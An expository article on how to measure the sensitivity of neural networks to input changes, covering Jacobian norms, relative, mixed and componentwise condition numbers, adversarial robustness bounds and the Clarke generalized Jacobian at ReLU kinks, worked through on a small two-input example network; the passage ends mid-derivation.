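# Measuring how sensitive a neural network's output is to its input when the network is not differentiable everywhere

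## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to its input?

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. The network's sensitivity at a given input is how far the output can move when the input moves a little. This matters because inputs are never exact. Cameras add noise, file formats round values off, and people sometimes alter inputs on purpose. Sensitivity is hard to measure partly because the usual tool for small changes is the derivative, and many networks have points where no derivative exists. Researchers have also proposed several measures of sensitivity, and the same network can have low sensitivity by one measure and high sensitivity by another.

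### Layers, kinks and steps

A standard feedforward network alternates affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer maps its input x to Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and the vector b are learned. The activation function then acts on each entry of the result. Without activation functions, the network would be a single affine map, however many layers it had. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is active when its argument is positive. Image networks often also contain max pooling, which replaces a small group of neighbouring values with the largest of them.

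ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so a network of affine layers and ReLUs computes a piecewise affine function. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri et al., 2018) describes the network as splitting the input space into disjoint regions and applying one affine map on each. Each region, called a linear region, is a set of inputs on which the same ReLUs are active.

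Where two regions meet, the function usually has a kink, where it stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope goes from 0 to 1, and max pooling has one wherever the two largest values tie. A function can also have a step, where the output itself jumps, as it does when a function rounds its input up to the next whole number. If the input increases from 0 to 0.001, ReLU's output increases by 0.001, while the rounded output increases by 1. A smaller increase in the input produces a proportionally smaller increase in ReLU's output, but the rounded output still increases by 1. The ratio of output change to input change therefore never exceeds 1 at ReLU's kink, but grows without limit at the step as the input change shrinks.

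Derivatives also mislead in the opposite direction near steps. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a critique of the robustness score CLEVER, Goodfellow (2018) uses the staircase h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, where ceil rounds up and c is the number of stairs per unit. With c = 255, this is ordinary 8-bit rounding. From a distance its graph looks like the line h(x) = x, but its derivative is zero except at the edges of the stairs.

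A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs is small enough to work out by hand and already has kinks:

N(x) = (2·ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2))

Its first affine layer computes x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 2, a ReLU acts on each, and a second affine layer doubles the first result. The kinks lie along two lines in the input plane. The ReLU that depends on x1 − x2 is active below the line x1 = x2, and the other ReLU is active above the line x1 + x2 = 2. The lines cross at right angles at (1, 1) and cut the plane into four linear regions. The input x = (2, 1) lies in the right-hand region, where both ReLUs are active. Both of their arguments equal 1 at this input, so the output is (2, 1).

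### The Jacobian and its norm

Comparing changes requires a measure of a vector's size, called a norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry in absolute value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The vector (3, 4) has Euclidean norm 5, ℓ∞ norm 4 and ℓ1 norm 7.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row for each output and one column for each input. When the input changes by a small vector d, the output changes by approximately Jd. In the right-hand region the example network is exactly the affine map (2x1 − 2x2, x1 + x2 − 2), so its Jacobian at (2, 1) is

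J = [[2, −2], [1, 1]]

and the approximation is exact as long as the perturbed input stays inside the region.

The induced norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For J, a perturbation (a, b) of Euclidean length 1 changes the output by (2(a − b), a + b), whose squared length is 4(a − b)² + (a + b)². Since (a − b)² and (a + b)² add up to 2 for any vector of length 1, the squared length is largest when (a − b)² = 2 and (a + b)² = 0, which happens when b = −a. The squared length is then 8, so the norm of J is √8 ≈ 2.83. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same small amount therefore moves the output 2.83 times as far as the input, while raising both by that amount moves it only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far.

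For Euclidean lengths, the induced norm equals the largest singular value of the matrix, also called its spectral norm (see the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). The value depends on the choice of norm, and with the ℓ∞ norm on both the input and the output, the same Jacobian has norm 4.

### When the output is a class

Many networks are classifiers. Their raw outputs, one per class, are called logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A final softmax function often turns the logits into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. If we treat the example network as a classifier, its logits at (2, 1) are 2 and 1, so it predicts class 1 with a margin of 1.

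*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) points out that the predicted class changes abruptly when an input crosses a decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the largest logit. The predicted class is therefore a step function of the input even when every logit is continuous. For this reason, the usual measures of sensitivity apply to the logits, and a further argument is needed to connect them to the predicted class.

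Adversarial examples make this connection urgent. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes them as modified samples that remain similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. According to Brau and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade classifiers by solving a minimisation problem for the perturbation, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) gives a typical case, in which a small network correctly classifies a handwritten 7 but classifies two slightly altered copies as an 8.

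The minimal adversarial perturbation at an input is the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call its size the minimum adversarial distortion, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it the local robust radius. For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the perturbation's Euclidean size is |w·x + b| divided by the norm of w. Deep networks have no such simple formula. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that deciding exactly whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the class is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that no known algorithm can decide it in every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

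The remaining option is to bound the minimal perturbation from above and below, and the two bounds require quite different methods. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. If it finds a perturbation of length 0.5, the minimal one is at most 0.5. A failed attack proves very little, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes this point explicitly. In the example network, lowering x1 by 0.5, to reach (1.5, 1), gives logits of 1 and 0.5, so the prediction is still class 1. Raising x2 by the same amount instead, to reach (2, 1.5), gives logits of 1 and 1.5, which changes the prediction.

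A proof of a lower bound, called a certificate, must cover every perturbation at once. The example network has a crude one. A perturbation of length r changes x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 by at most √2·r each. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the first logit falls by at most 2√2·r and the second rises by at most √2·r. The margin of 1 therefore shrinks by at most 3√2·r, and the class cannot change while r is below 1/(3√2) ≈ 0.236. Together with the successful attack, this places the minimal perturbation between 0.236 and 0.5. The certificate is conservative because it adds two worst cases that no single perturbation can produce together, and Zhao notes that certificates are often conservative in the same way. Goodfellow criticizes evaluation by attack because security guarantees need a lower bound and attacks give only an upper bound.

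Neither bound depends on whether the prediction is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate there only guarantees, as Brau and colleagues put it, that the model stays confidently wrong nearby. Robust accuracy does account for correctness. In practice, it is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack of a stated size. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured share can only overstate the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly classified inputs with a large enough certificate, so it can only understate that share.

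Robust accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy even for networks built to resist attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gathered results for 186 such models, all tested with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of the untouched test images and 75.28% of them after AutoAttack has shifted each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The 98 models in that comparison average 87.49% before the attack and 53.44% after it. When the perturbation is instead limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, the average robust accuracy is 76.36%, but that figure comes from a different group of 20 models, so the change of norm may not fully explain the difference. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the norm and radius, both of which Zhao includes in the definition.

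### Choices built into every measure

Sensitivity can be measured for the worst perturbation or for a typical one. The spectral norm of the Jacobian measures the worst case. Novak and colleagues wanted the average case, so they use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and compute it on the class probabilities. They justify this by showing that if independent Gaussian noise of variance ε is added to each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is approximately ε times the squared Frobenius norm. For the example network at (2, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The noise has an expected squared length of 2ε, so the network amplifies random noise by a factor of about √5 ≈ 2.24, not far below the worst case of 2.83.

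With two inputs, average-case and worst-case sensitivity cannot differ much. Beerens and Higham's network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs. A Jacobian with ten rows has at most ten nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is at most √10 times its spectral norm. The length of the noise is typically √784 = 28 times its size in one pixel. The network therefore typically amplifies random noise by at most √10/28, or about a ninth, of the worst-case factor. This helps explain Brau and colleagues' remark that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the average-case view to the predicted class by measuring the probability that a random perturbation leaves it unchanged.

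Measures also differ in whether the perturbation has a definite size. The Jacobian describes the limit of ever smaller changes. At (2, 1), raising x2 by 0.5 changes the output by exactly what the Jacobian implies. But raising x2 by 2 moves the input across the line x1 = x2, which switches off the first ReLU, so the output is (0, 3) rather than the (−2, 3) that the Jacobian implies. The minimal adversarial perturbation has a finite size. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region of finite radius.

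Finally, a change can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 is an absolute change of 0.5. The relative change is 22% if measured normwise, against the length √5 of the whole input, and 50% if measured componentwise, against the entry's own value. The two altered 7s that Beerens and Higham print show how the choice of measure affects an attack. One comes from DeepFool, which keeps the Euclidean length of the perturbation small, and it has visible smears across the blank background. For the other, they measured each pixel's change against that pixel's own value, so a pixel with value zero could not change. Its background stays clean, and the digit looks as if it were written with a blotchy pen. Numerical analysts have long preferred relative changes for both input and output. Their standard measure, the relative condition number, is the largest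 relative change in the output per unit of relative change in the input, in the limit of small perturbations.

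## How is a relative condition number defined for a network?

Numerical analysts devised the relative condition number to measure how much errors in a calculation's input could affect its result. It applies to any function from vectors to vectors, so it can be used for networks without modification. There are several versions, which measure perturbations differently, and for some functions their values differ by a factor of 100.

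### From the definition to a formula

Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, credits the general theory to Rice, who published it in 1966. Take a function f and an input x, with neither x nor f(x) equal to zero. A perturbation d changes the input by the relative amount ‖d‖/‖x‖ and the output by the relative amount ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖/‖f(x)‖. Dividing the output's relative change by the input's gives the factor by which f amplifies that perturbation. The condition number is the largest such factor over all perturbations up to relative size ε, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero:

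cond(f, x) = lim (ε → 0) sup (0 < ‖d‖ ≤ ε‖x‖) of (‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) / (‖d‖ / ‖x‖)

Here sup denotes the supremum, or least upper bound, which is used instead of the maximum because there may be no perturbation that attains it. Shrinking ε removes perturbations from the set considered, so the supremum cannot increase. The limit therefore always exists, though it may be infinite.

If f is differentiable at x, the limit turns into a formula. Differentiability means that f(x + d) = f(x) + Jd + r(d), where J is the Jacobian and the remainder r(d) becomes negligible compared with ‖d‖ as d shrinks. The amplification factor is then ‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ times ‖Jd + r(d)‖/‖d‖. Halving d leaves ‖Jd‖/‖d‖ unchanged, so the supremum of that ratio is the induced norm ‖J‖ however small ε is, and the remainder drops out in the limit. What is left is

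cond(f, x) = ‖J‖·‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

For the example network at (2, 1), the input and the output both have length √5, so the condition number equals the norm of the Jacobian, √8 ≈ 2.83. This equality depends on the chosen input. At (3, 1), in the same linear region, the Jacobian is the same but the output is (4, 2), and the condition number is 2.

Without the two divisions, the same limit gives the absolute condition number, which the University of Utah's *Lecture notes* on conditioning identify with ‖J‖ for smooth functions. The absolute and relative numbers can differ widely. For the natural logarithm, the relative condition number is 1/|log x|. At x = 1.01, the absolute number (the slope) is about 1, but the relative number is about 100 because the output is only about 0.01. A relative condition number can also be less than 1, as it is at x = 148, where it is about 0.2.

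The limit definition contains no derivative, so it still gives a value at a kink. The formula needs a substitute for J there, and the usual candidate is Clarke's generalized Jacobian.

### Backward error

Suppose a computer working in low precision returns ŷ instead of the exact output f(x). The forward error is the relative distance between ŷ and f(x). The backward error is the smallest relative change to the input that would make ŷ the exact output. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, credit James Wilkinson with developing the idea in the 1950s and 1960s from earlier work by von Neumann, Goldstine and Turing. Backward error helps separate two causes of an inaccurate result, a sensitive problem and a bad algorithm. If the input was already uncertain by 1%, an algorithm with a backward error of 1% is as accurate as the input justifies.

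The condition number links the two errors. To first order,

forward error ≤ condition number × backward error

This bound follows from the definition, since ŷ = f(x + d) for some small d and f amplifies the relative size of d by at most the condition number. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, call it a rule of thumb and note that the two sides can be approximately equal. They are exactly equal if the example network at (2, 1) returns (2.04, 1) instead of (2, 1). Only the input (2.01, 0.99) would produce that output exactly, so the backward error is 0.0141/√5, or 0.63%. The forward error is 0.04/√5, or 1.79%, which is 2.83 times as much.

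A small condition number keeps the forward error small but can make the backward error large. For example, the activation function tanh is almost flat far from zero, where its output approaches −1 or 1. At an input of 5, its condition number is about 0.0009, so a relative rounding error in the output corresponds to a relative change in the input about 1,100 times as large. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore suggest using higher precision where tanh is near its limits.

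An attacker can ask the same question as the numerical analyst, but about an output he wants instead of one a computer returned. The 2021 work used this to construct adversarial attacks, and Beerens and Higham describe the basic method. They replace the network by its linear approximation, so that a perturbation d produces the output ŷ when Jd = ŷ − f(x). They then look for the shortest d that gives the target class the largest logit in ŷ. The linear approximation may be inaccurate over that distance, so they use only the direction of d and take the smallest step along it that changes the network's actual classification. In the example network, the approximation is exact near (2, 1). The logits tie where 2(x1 − x2) = x1 + x2 − 2, and the nearest such point is (1.9, 1.3), where both logits equal 1.2. Its distance from (2, 1) is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316, between the bounds of 0.236 and 0.5 found earlier,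 and the corresponding backward error is 14%.

### Measuring entry by entry

A norm combines all the entries of a vector into one number, so a small entry can double without changing the norm much. Rounding, however, changes each stored number by a small fraction of its own size. *Mixed, Componentwise, and Structured Condition Numbers* (Gohberg and Koltracht, 1993) therefore introduced alternatives to the normwise condition number, which goes back to Turing. A componentwise condition number uses the largest relative change in any entry of the input and the largest in any entry of the output. A mixed condition number does this for only one of the two and uses a norm for the other.

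Normwise and componentwise condition numbers can differ enormously. A reader asked Nicholas Higham about a linear system whose matrix has 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its normwise condition number is 10¹⁰, so ten digits of accuracy appear to be at risk. But the system is two separate equations, and each unknown is one number divided by another. A relative error of ε in every number therefore causes a relative change of only about 2ε in each unknown. Higham replied that the componentwise theory handles such cases.

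To derive the componentwise formula, write the change in input entry j as vj·xj, with every |vj| at most ε. To first order, output i then changes by the sum over j of Jij·xj·vj. The worst case is the one in which all the signs line up, so dividing by the output's own value gives

componentwise condition number = max over i of (Σj |Jij|·|xj|) / |fi(x)|

At (2, 1) the first output of the example network gives (2·2 + 2·1)/2 = 3 and the second gives (1·2 + 1·1)/1 = 3, so the componentwise condition number is 3. The faulty output (2.04, 1) has a componentwise backward error of 1% and a componentwise forward error of 2%, which is within the bound of 3%.

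The 3 comes entirely from subtraction. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, split the error in each entry of a layer into two factors. One is the condition number of the weighted sum, which is the sum of the absolute values of its terms divided by the absolute value of the sum. The other is the condition number of the activation function, which is 1 for an active ReLU. For x1 − x2 at (2, 1), the weighted sum contributes (2 + 1)/1 = 3. Raising x1 by 1% and lowering x2 by 1% raises the difference by 3%, from 1 to 1.03. Their algorithm computes a whole layer in low precision, estimates the condition number of each entry, and recomputes in higher precision only the entries where it is large.

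### The versions in use for networks

In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) use the plain normwise definition to measure robustness. They also take the supremum of this condition number over all inputs to get a single number for the whole network, the relative counterpart of a global Lipschitz constant. They try to keep that number small during training through a bound built from the layers.

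Beerens and Higham compute two numbers for each image. The first, μ2, is ‖J‖·‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ with Euclidean norms. The second, μ∞, is the largest entry of |J|·|x| divided by the largest entry of |f(x)|, where the bars denote entry-by-entry absolute values. They call μ∞ componentwise, but it is mixed in Gohberg and Koltracht's terms because it measures the output by a norm. A pixel with value zero adds nothing to μ∞, even if the logits depend strongly on it.

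Rounding affects the weights as well as the input, and Beuzeville and colleagues let both vary. The Jacobian in their componentwise condition number has a column for every weight as well as every input. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2024) write out this matrix layer by layer in an earlier version of the analysis, *Deterministic and probabilistic backward error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. The block for a layer's weights combines the values entering that layer with the derivative of the final output with respect to the layer's weighted sums.

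The second output of the example network is w·(a·x1 + b·x2 − c), with w = a = b = 1 and c = 2. If all six quantities can change by a fraction ε at (2, 1), the term a·x1 changes by up to 4ε, b·x2 by 2ε, and c by 2ε, and the change in w adds another ε. The output is 1, so its relative change is up to 9ε. The same calculation for the first output gives 7ε. The condition number is the larger coefficient, 9, which is three times its value when only the input is perturbed. Multiplying the condition number by a backward error gives a valid forward error bound only if both allow the same quantities to vary.

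*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic use of all the versions. It derives normwise, componentwise and both kinds of mixed condition number for the normalisation steps that recur throughout a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. One such step, RMSNorm, essentially divides a vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If the gains are all equal and the small constant that prevents division by zero is negligible, the paper's formulas give a normwise condition number of 1 for every input and a componentwise one that never exceeds 2. The mixed version that measures the input by its length and the output entry by entry has no upper bound. For the vector (100, 1) it is 100. Raising the second entry from 1 to 2 moves the vector by only 1% of its length but nearly doubles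 the second output.

For the example network at (2, 1), the versions happen to lie much closer together:

| Input change measured by | Output change measured by | Value at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | Euclidean norm (μ2) | 2.83 |
| ℓ∞ norm | ℓ∞ norm | 4 |
| each entry | ℓ∞ norm (μ∞) | 3 |
| Euclidean norm | each entry | 3.16 |
| each entry | each entry | 3 |
| each entry, weights and biases included | each entry | 9 |

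### What the division buys and what it costs

The relative condition number does not depend on the choice of units, because it divides the change in input by ‖x‖ and the change in output by ‖f(x)‖. If a programmer stores pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusts the first layer to match, the norm of the Jacobian falls by a factor of 255, although the network's outputs don't change. The relative condition number stays the same because ‖x‖ grows by that factor. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the Jacobian norm tenfold but changes neither the relative condition number nor any prediction. Savostianova and colleagues prefer a relative measure because models and data can be arbitrarily large or small.

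The componentwise condition number also stays the same when the unit of a single entry changes. If x1 in the example network is a length in metres, converting it to millimetres changes the input (2, 1) to (2000, 1). The normwise condition number then rises from 2.83 to about 2,000, while the componentwise one remains 3. This difference matters a great deal for a network that takes in a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, but little for one that takes in pixels, which share a scale.

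Both versions depend on where zero lies. Many image pipelines subtract an average value from every pixel before the first layer, which changes ‖x‖ but not the network's behaviour. If we subtract 1 from both inputs of the example network and adjust its biases to compensate, the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The Jacobian and the output stay the same, but the normwise condition number falls to 1.26 and the componentwise one to 1. If we add 10 instead, they rise to 20.6 and 23. Every absolute perturbation still has the same effect, so comparing two networks' condition numbers is of little use unless their inputs have the same origin. Shifting all the logits by a constant distorts the measure in a similar way.

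This dependence on the origin also appears inside a transformer. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides by the length, so it gives the same output for (−1, 0, 1) and (99, 100, 101). Under the same simplifications, the results of Budzinskiy and colleagues give a normwise condition number of 1 at the first input and about 122 at the second. Here the larger number reflects a real danger, because a 1% error in one entry of (99, 100, 101) is as large as the differences between the entries, which are all that LayerNorm preserves. The origin is therefore meaningful for rounding errors, which scale with the stored values, but arbitrary for camera noise or an attacker's budget of 8/255 per pixel, which do not.

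The componentwise attacks of Beerens and Higham depend on the origin even more visibly. They leave the background unchanged only because the data set stores it as zero. If someone inverted the images, the same rule would leave the solid ink unchanged and allow changes only elsewhere.

### When the output is zero

The condition number grows without bound as the input approaches a point where the output is zero. At (1.01, 1), the example network has the same Jacobian as at (2, 1), but its output is only (0.02, 0.01). The normwise condition number there is about 180, and the componentwise one is 201. At (1, 1), the output is zero, but it is nonzero at some inputs arbitrarily close by, so no finite value can describe the relative change.

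ReLU often produces exact zeros. In the whole region to the left of (1, 1), for example at (0, 1), both ReLUs are inactive, so the output is (0, 0), the Jacobian is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Larger networks rarely produce an all-zero vector of logits, because their last layer is usually affine with no ReLU after it. But their hidden layers routinely produce zeros, and any layer-by-layer analysis has to deal with them. Savostianova and colleagues list several activation functions whose condition number stays below a fixed bound, including leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. ReLU itself is not on the list. At the input (−100, 0.01), for example, ReLU outputs (0, 0.01) and its normwise condition number is 10,000.

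Numerical analysts handle zeros in different ways. Beuzeville and colleagues assume that the output is not zero. The definitions in *A note on condition numbers for generalized inverse* (2026) also require a nonzero output vector, but they allow individual zero entries and measure changes to those in absolute terms. Budzinskiy and colleagues set 0/0 to 0 and any other number divided by zero to infinity, as does *Componentwise condition numbers of random sparse matrices* (2008). With this convention, they don't need to assume a nonzero output, but the condition number can be infinite. The convention also makes the condition number 0 throughout the region where both ReLUs are inactive.

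The choice between these conventions can determine whether the condition number is finite or infinite. At (1.5, 0.5), the example network outputs (2, 0), and the second ReLU is exactly at its kink. The normwise condition number is 2.24. The componentwise condition number is infinite if any change from zero is treated as infinite, because raising x1 slightly makes the second output positive. It is 2 if changes to that output are measured in absolute terms.

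El arar and colleagues consider perturbations of finite size. They assign an inactive ReLU the value 0 if it stays inactive after the perturbation and infinity if it switches on. Switching on requires a relative error of more than 100% in the ReLU's argument, and they call the infinity "largely an artifact" of measuring errors relatively. But cancellation can easily produce errors that large. At (1, 1.01), the argument x1 − x2 is −0.01, and raising x1 by 1% while lowering x2 by 1% makes it positive.

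### Other quantities called condition numbers

The best-known condition number describes a matrix, not a function at an input. For an invertible matrix A it is ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖, which with Euclidean norms equals the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Nicholas Higham points out that this is the conditioning of inverting A. A network multiplies by its weight matrices instead of inverting them, and the relative condition number of x ↦ Ax is ‖A‖·‖x‖/‖Ax‖, which depends on x. If A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, its matrix condition number is 100, but the relative condition number of x ↦ Ax is 1 at (1, 0) and reaches 100 only at inputs along (0, 1). The two quantities are equal only at the worst x, although Savostianova and colleagues equate them for linear functions at every x. They differ even at the worst x when A has more columns than rows, because A then sends some nonzero inputs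 to zero.

*Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)* (2025), a method for controlling the singular values of weight matrices during training, applies the matrix condition number to the network's Jacobian. This number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and it measures how unevenly the network stretches different directions. In the right-hand region of the example network, the Jacobian has singular values √8 and √2, so the ratio is 2. Its formula includes neither the input nor the output. It is 2 at both (2, 1) and (1.01, 1), although the relative condition number at (1.01, 1) is about 180.

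Xia and Zhou (2025), in *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function*, study how well a single layer ReLU(Ax + b) preserves distances. They divide its upper Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs, by its lower one, the smallest such ratio. They prove that this quotient is at least √2 for every weight matrix and bias. The main step of the proof compares a vector x of length 1 with −x when the bias is zero. Wherever one of them activates a ReLU, the other leaves it at zero, so the two outputs are at right angles and their squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths. Each squared length is at most U², where U is the upper constant, while the squared distance between x and −x is 4. The squared lower constant is therefore at most 2U²/4 = U²/2, so the quotient is at least √2. A bias cannot bring it below √2, because the bias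 becomes negligible for very large inputs.

For layers with random Gaussian weights, no bias and many more outputs than inputs, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to √2. It may be far larger for narrower layers. Xia and Zhou cite a result that, as the input dimension grows, such random layers with at most 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs almost surely send two different inputs to the same output, which makes the ratio infinite. The ratio is also infinite for the example network's first layer, which sends an entire region to zero. The ratio rises when a layer loses differences between inputs, even though this loss can make a network less sensitive.

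Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, define their estimator as the maximum ratio of the relative change in output to the relative change in input. They cannot compute this maximum exactly, so they evaluate the ratio for sampled perturbations. They used DeepFool to perturb 16,500 photographs for two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. The average ratio was about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, and the largest values were 651 and 825. Random perturbations of the same size gave averages below 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19.

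Those averages depend on the perturbations as much as on the networks. Even the DeepFool figures may not be worst cases, because a different perturbation of the same length could change the logits more. Maheshwari and colleagues use the ratios to calculate how much precision the input needs. They get 8 bits from the DeepFool averages and 11 from the largest values, but add that fewer may suffice where errors are random and occasional misclassification is harmless.

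## What does the Jacobian mean where a network has kinks?

The formula ‖J‖·‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ for the relative condition number contains the Jacobian, but a network with ReLUs or max pooling has no Jacobian at its kinks. The formula's derivation also fails there, because it assumes that f(x + d) equals f(x) + Jd up to a remainder that becomes negligible as d shrinks. At the input (2, 2), the example network outputs (0, 2), and the first ReLU is exactly at its kink. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by s changes the output by (4s, 0), while lowering x1 and raising x2 by s doesn't change it. A matrix that sends (s, −s) to (4s, 0) must send (−s, s) to (−4s, 0), so no matrix fits both observations. The closest-fitting matrix predicts changes of (2s, 0) and (−2s, 0). Each prediction is wrong by 2s, which is 1.41 times the length of the perturbation, however small s is.

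Kinks are common, and a designer can't simply remove them. Every ReLU can add a surface of them, and large networks have millions of ReLUs. On this view, a condition number computed from the Jacobian is undefined exactly where the network's behaviour changes.

The objection to the formula is correct, but the limit definition still gives a value at (2, 2). The remaining questions are how often the formula fails and what can replace J where it does.

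### Almost every input has a Jacobian

A function is Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs, the change in output is at most some constant L times the change in input. Networks of affine layers, ReLUs and max pooling are Lipschitz because an affine layer stretches differences by at most the norm of its weight matrix, ReLU never enlarges them, and max pooling enlarges them by at most a fixed factor. Multiplying these factors gives a valid L. In the example network, the two weight matrices have norms √2 and 2, so L = 2√2 ≈ 2.83 works. Rounding has no such bound, so this argument does not cover networks with steps.

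The bound implies that the condition number under the limit definition is at most L·‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ wherever the output is nonzero, so it is finite even at a kink.

By Rademacher's theorem, a function that is Lipschitz on an open set is differentiable at almost every point of it, so the inputs without a Jacobian have measure zero. In the plane, this means they have no area. For a general Lipschitz function these inputs can form a complicated set, but for a ReLU network they lie on finitely many flat pieces, each with at least one dimension fewer than the input space. In the example network they are the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 2.

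Away from these pieces the Jacobian has an explicit formula. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, write it as a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix after each ReLU layer, which has a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. For the example network this gives

J = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] · [[a, 0], [0, b]] · [[1, −1], [1, 1]] = [[2a, −2a], [b, b]]

where a and b are each 0 or 1. The matrix is the same throughout a linear region, so the linear approximation is exact there, as it was at (2, 1). A network with a curved activation function such as tanh is differentiable everywhere, but its Jacobian is usually only an approximation at any distance greater than zero.

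A ReLU with an argument of zero does not always cause a kink in the network's output. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, because the two kinks cancel. Where a kink remains, one option is to choose a single matrix to stand in for the Jacobian. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines a "formal Jacobian" at every input as a proxy for the true one. Standard software also returns a single matrix, though not always a meaningful one. The other option is to keep all the matrices that describe the network near the kink.

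### The Clarke generalized Jacobian

Luo and colleagues trace this second approach to a 1975 paper by Frank Clarke. The Clarke generalized Jacobian at x is a set that contains the limits of Jacobians along all sequences of points that converge to x, where the network is differentiable at each point and the Jacobians also converge. The set also contains all weighted averages of these limits, which makes it their convex hull. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Inside a linear region, every limit is the same matrix, so the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

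Clarke's set is never empty, because Rademacher's theorem guarantees differentiable points arbitrarily close to x and the Lipschitz bound limits the size of their Jacobians. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) adds that for functions with one output the set is also convex and compact, so some element of it has the largest norm. Clarke's set is one of several generalized derivatives, as *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) points out, but it is the usual choice in work on Lipschitz constants.

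For piecewise functions, the set can be found without examining sequences. *Technical results on the convergence of quasi-Newton methods for nonsmooth optimization* (2025) gives the set for a function with one output as the convex hull of the gradients of its "essentially active" pieces. A piece is essentially active at x if it coincides with the function on full-dimensional regions that reach x, not only at x itself. The same method works for a ReLU network with several outputs, where the set consists of all weighted averages of the Jacobians of the linear regions that meet at x.

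Two regions of the example network meet at (2, 2). Below the line x1 = x2 the Jacobian is [[2, −2], [1, 1]], and above it the Jacobian is [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The generalized Jacobian is therefore the set

[[2t, −2t], [1, 1]] for t between 0 and 1

At (1, 1), where all four regions meet, the set has two free parameters and consists of the matrices [[2s, −2s], [t, t]].

At (2, 2), the two rows are at right angles, so the singular values are the lengths of the rows, √8·t and √2. The norm is the larger of the two, which is √2 up to t = 1/2 and then rises to √8 at t = 1. The input has length √8 and the output has length 2, so the largest norm gives a relative condition number of √8·√8/2 = 4.

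The limit definition gives the same value without using Clarke's set. The directional derivative of f at x in the direction d is the rate at which the output changes as the input leaves x along d. Piecewise smooth functions have a directional derivative at every point and in every direction, as *An algorithm for computing an element of the Clarke generalized Jacobian* (2011) notes. For the example network at (2, 2) it is

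(2·ReLU(d1 − d2), d1 + d2)

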